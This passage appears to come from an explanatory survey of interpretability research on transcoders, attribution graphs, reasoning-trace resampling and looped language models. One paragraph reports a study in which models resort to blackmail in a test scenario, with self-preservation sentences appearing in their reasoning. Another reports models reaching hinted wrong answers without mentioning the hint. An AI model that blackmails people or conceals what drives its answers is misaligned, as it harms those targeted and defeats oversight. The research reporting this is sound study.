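The team trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced every output, but none of its second-layer features became active. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. One of them responds only when a and c are true and b and d are false, and it produces e, g and i together. A graph built from this transcoder would show the inputs causing i with no step in between. When the team trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second one learned the real intermediate step.

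This difference can lead a reader to wrongly predict the effect of an intervention. On the input just described, e and g are both 1, so i is 1. Removing e from the original network lowers i to 0, but a reader of the cross-layer graph would expect i to stay at 1, because the graph has no path from e to i.

Training encourages such shortcuts because it rewards accurate outputs and penalises active features. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training these transcoders, charges each feature

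tanh(C·z·‖W‖)

where z is the feature's activity, C is a constant, and ‖W‖ is the length of all its outgoing weights joined into one vector. If a feature writes to four layers with a strength of 1 each, this length is √4 = 2. With C·z = 1, the feature costs tanh(2) = 0.96. Four separate features that each write to one layer would cost 4·tanh(1) = 3.05. One early feature that writes to many layers is therefore much cheaper than a chain of features that follows the model's own steps.

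The team proposes measuring the length separately for each layer and adding the results. In the example, this would raise the penalty only from 0.96 to tanh(4), or 0.999, because tanh never exceeds 1. That may be why an informal trial of the change on Qwen 3 models barely changed how active features were spread across layers.

The evidence from real language models is preliminary. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs of Gemma-2 2B made with a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers, while in graphs made with per-layer transcoders, the contributions built up evenly across layers. But different groups trained the two sets of Gemma transcoders, so this difference may have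 other causes.

Larger models don't always show the same crowding in the first layer. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and let it divide 360 active features per token among the layers. It used the most features in layer 16, about 14, and fewer than one on average in the last layer. Layer 3 also received nearly 14, although early layers are easy to imitate. Zhuo and colleagues think this is because early features can write to all later layers with little overhead. The incentive to use early features therefore seems real, but its effect varies between models.

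Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can also support different explanations of the same answer. Gemma-2 2B completes a list of verbs from a common software licence with "sell". The per-layer graph showed general features for present-tense verbs working with features for words such as "sell" and "sale". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and suggested that the model had memorised the licence. The verb features activated on 11 of 20 new prompts that listed verbs and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them changed the model's prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the verb features matter, but the team acknowledges that the cross-layer graph could still be right about this case.

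Some readers asked whether the shortcut matters if the transcoder gives the right output for every input. It matters to anyone who wants to know how the network reaches its answer, because a model that looks up an answer may fail on new inputs where one that works it out would succeed. A more specific objection was that an unfaithful graph is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions, so the team should have tested inputs other than +1 and −1. The team hadn't tested any, but removing e is a comparable test, and there the graph gives a wrong prediction. Another reader thought the licence example might show only that one transcoder missed one feature. The team replied that the penalty makes such omissions systematic, a claim their toy network supports better than the licence example does.

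### When output becomes input

A language model may write thousands of tokens in reply to one question, each in a separate forward pass. An attribution graph for the 50th token treats the first 49 as given. It can show that the model relied on a word it had written earlier, but not why the model wrote that word or what it would have written after a different one.

Researchers can make more than one graph. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one for each step of a model's written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens to make a graph for each sentence. These graphs describe the text the model wrote and leave out the other texts it could have written from the same starting point.

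Researchers have to run the model to see what feedback does. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on. The wording settled into a short cycle among a few similar versions, much like the equation with r = 3.2. Changing the generation settings, or alternating between prompts or models, disrupted the cycle only slightly.

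*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which each model's output became its next input. Some runs settled, some oscillated and some kept wandering. The paper warns that claims about basins of attraction are more fragile for these loops than for systems where researchers directly specify how one state leads to the next.

Models can also get stuck repeating a phrase, and whether they escape depends on a setting called temperature. The model divides its scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Suppose the token that continues the repetition scores 6 points above the only alternative. At a temperature of 1, the model leaves the loop about once in 400 tokens. At 0.5, the gap doubles to 12 points, and the model leaves about once in 160,000.

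Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, found this kind of relationship in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open language models. The gap also grew as the repetition went on, then levelled off. This growth is a form of positive feedback, because each repetition makes another more likely. The temperature needed to escape the repetition fell as the generated text got longer, since a longer run gives the model more chances to leave it. An attribution graph of one pass could show why the model favours the repeated token in that pass, but seeing the gap grow requires following it over many passes.

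### Which sentences change the answer

Many current language models write out long reasoning before they answer. Researchers can stop a model at any sentence and rerun it from that point many times. This kind of experiment is much easier with a language model than with a cell, because a biologist can rarely restart the same cell from exactly the same state.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how each sentence affected the final answer in 20 reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter model. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that started right after it and 100 that started right before it, so that the model could write a different sentence. From the second group, they kept only the continuations whose new sentence differed in meaning from the original, then compared the two groups' final answers. The average trace had 144 sentences, so fully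 analyzing one takes more than 14,000 continuations.

In one trace, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first worked towards 20, because each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count. The chance of a correct answer fell over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first.

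An older method, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, missed the importance of sentence 13. By then the model had chosen a good plan but hadn't yet done the calculation. Across the 20 traces, the older method gave the most importance to calculations, whereas resampling gave more to sentences where the model planned or expressed doubt. A calculation that the answer depends on may still have little effect in the resampling test if an earlier plan makes the model almost certain to do it.

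Bogdan and colleagues also blocked attention to each sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention is meant to measure direct effects, while resampling includes indirect ones. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) develops another method based on masking parts of the text, partly because resampling takes so much compute.

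Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning trace once may not remove its influence, because the model can write the same idea again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. They tested this in a scenario where models resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail, although a reader of a single trace could easily have concluded that self-preservation was the motive. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

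The model can also work around sentences that someone else inserts. When Macar and colleagues added handwritten objections to the blackmail plan, or sentences taken from other traces, the decision changed little. Objections the model itself had produced at the same point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated the blackmail. So a small effect from a handwritten edit is weak evidence that the idea in it doesn't matter.

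Another of their experiments shows how small influences build up. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the first part of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. An attribution graph for any one token would probably miss an effect spread over so many sentences.

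Reading the text is also a poor way to find the important steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared two similar sentences from a geometry problem in which the model wondered whether it had made an error. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second uncovered an earlier sign error in placing one point and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Steps with a large effect were relatively rare, and language models asked to pick them out from the text did much worse than the resampling data would allow.

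Du and colleagues also report that in a small Qwen3 model, turning on longer reasoning raised the share of responses that already had a high chance of success at the first step from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it starts writing. But they estimated the chance of success by letting the model reason to the end, so a high value could also mean that the model reliably finds the answer by many different routes.

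If the experimenter limits the length of the continuations, the success rate can jump late in a trace simply because the remaining work begins to fit within the limit. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested this by comparing continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Among 178 combinations of a problem and a small model, Bulut found only one where the partial reasoning clearly allowed a success that a fresh attempt could not match. The count is low partly because some problems were too hard, and 84 of the combinations never reached the threshold for a solution. In all nine cases with an exact comparison, continuing did better than starting again. Overall, the earlier reasoning helped mostly by saving tokens.

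### Models that repeat their layers

Looped, or depth-recurrent, models have feedback even before they produce a token, because they pass their internal state through the same block of layers several times. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two opening layers, four repeated layers and two closing layers. With 32 repetitions, a graph showing every step separately would need 132 layers. A graph showing only the eight distinct layers would need an arrow back to the start of the repeated block, like a wiring diagram with a feedback loop.

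*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which introduced Huginn, followed the internal states of selected tokens over many repetitions. Many reached a fixed point, a state that another repetition leaves unchanged. Others moved in orbits or drifted steadily in one direction. The paper suggests that the model might use orbits in arithmetic and drift to count repetitions, but does not test either idea.

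Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, later checked every token in a test set of school mathematics problems. Only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to reach a fixed point, rising to 0.14% with the long system prompt used for the original plots of orbits. The percentages depend on the detection program's settings, but such tokens were rare under all the settings the team tried. Orbits do occur, but the selected examples made them look more common than they are.

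Three of the four looped models in the main analysis settled, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Blayney and colleagues describe the settled models as following a "cyclic trajectory", meaning that each layer in the block has its own fixed point. The state changes from layer to layer, but it is the same after a given layer in every repetition. This differs from the oscillation of the repressilator, whose protein levels keep rising and falling.

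The team also ran an experiment much like the comparisons of gene networks with one diagram and different parameters. They trained small looped models that differed in one number, ρ, which sets how much of the state carries over directly to the next repetition. Leaving out the nonlinear part, the state follows

x_next = ρ·x + b

where b is the input that the model adds each time. With ρ = 0.25, x settles at 1.33·b. With ρ = 1, it grows by b in every repetition and never settles. Starting from zero, it would reach 16·b after 16 repetitions and 128·b after 128.

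The trained models behaved similarly. Training used at most 16 repetitions, but the team tested the models with up to 128. The model with ρ = 0.25 remained stable. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 repetitions. A drawing of the layers and connections would be the same for both models.

Models with the same design and number of repetitions can also behave differently because of how they were trained. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, trained models to use five repetitions. They traced errors back through all five when training one version, and through only the last two when training the other. When both ran for 64 repetitions, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by more than 25% in the first version and by at most 2% in the second.

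Researchers disagree about whether looped models should settle at a fixed point. Huang and colleagues favour fixed points because they make training and use more efficient, but they call the question "contested". Blayney and colleagues say it remains unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that performance typically peaks at a certain number of repetitions and then falls sharply. It's also uncertain what the repetitions do. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes the evidence that they carry out a hidden version of written reasoning as mixed.

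### Where the comparison with biology is only an analogy

The mathematics of feedback applies directly to looped models. One rule acts repeatedly on a state of fixed size, so researchers can look for fixed points and calculate whether small disturbances grow. Blayney and colleagues did this for the linear part of a looped version of Llama. The value corresponding to ρ was 0.48, and stability requires a value below 1. The mathematics also fits repeated paraphrasing reasonably well, because each new text replaces the last and the same text can return.

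Ordinary text generation is less like a cell. The model adds each token to everything it has already written, so its full input keeps growing and doesn't return to an earlier state. A model that repeats a phrase is in a cycle only if we ignore this growing text. Farid's results suggest that we shouldn't ignore it, because the gap that holds the model in the loop changes as the repetitions accumulate. Random choice also matters, and it resembles the fluctuations that flip a genetic switch more than the smooth rate equations used for most of the networks described earlier.

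Other parts of the biological theory have no established counterpart for language models. Thomas's rules require a diagram that combines the influences from every state of a network, but an attribution graph shows influences for only one prompt, and a feature's effect can change between prompts. A deleted sentence may reappear because the model contains a negative feedback loop or because it has several ways to reach the same idea, and resampling doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

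*Chaos in reason* (2026) describes measures of stability and divergence as a complement to circuit analysis, but says that unified analysis of language models in these terms remains limited. Farid reviews about 200 papers and marks each proposed link between language models and dynamical systems as proved, measured or conjectured. The measured results don't yet give much practical control. Farid used the analysis of repetition to design controllers that adjust a model as it writes. These controllers removed the repetitive loops but did no better than the best fixed temperature.
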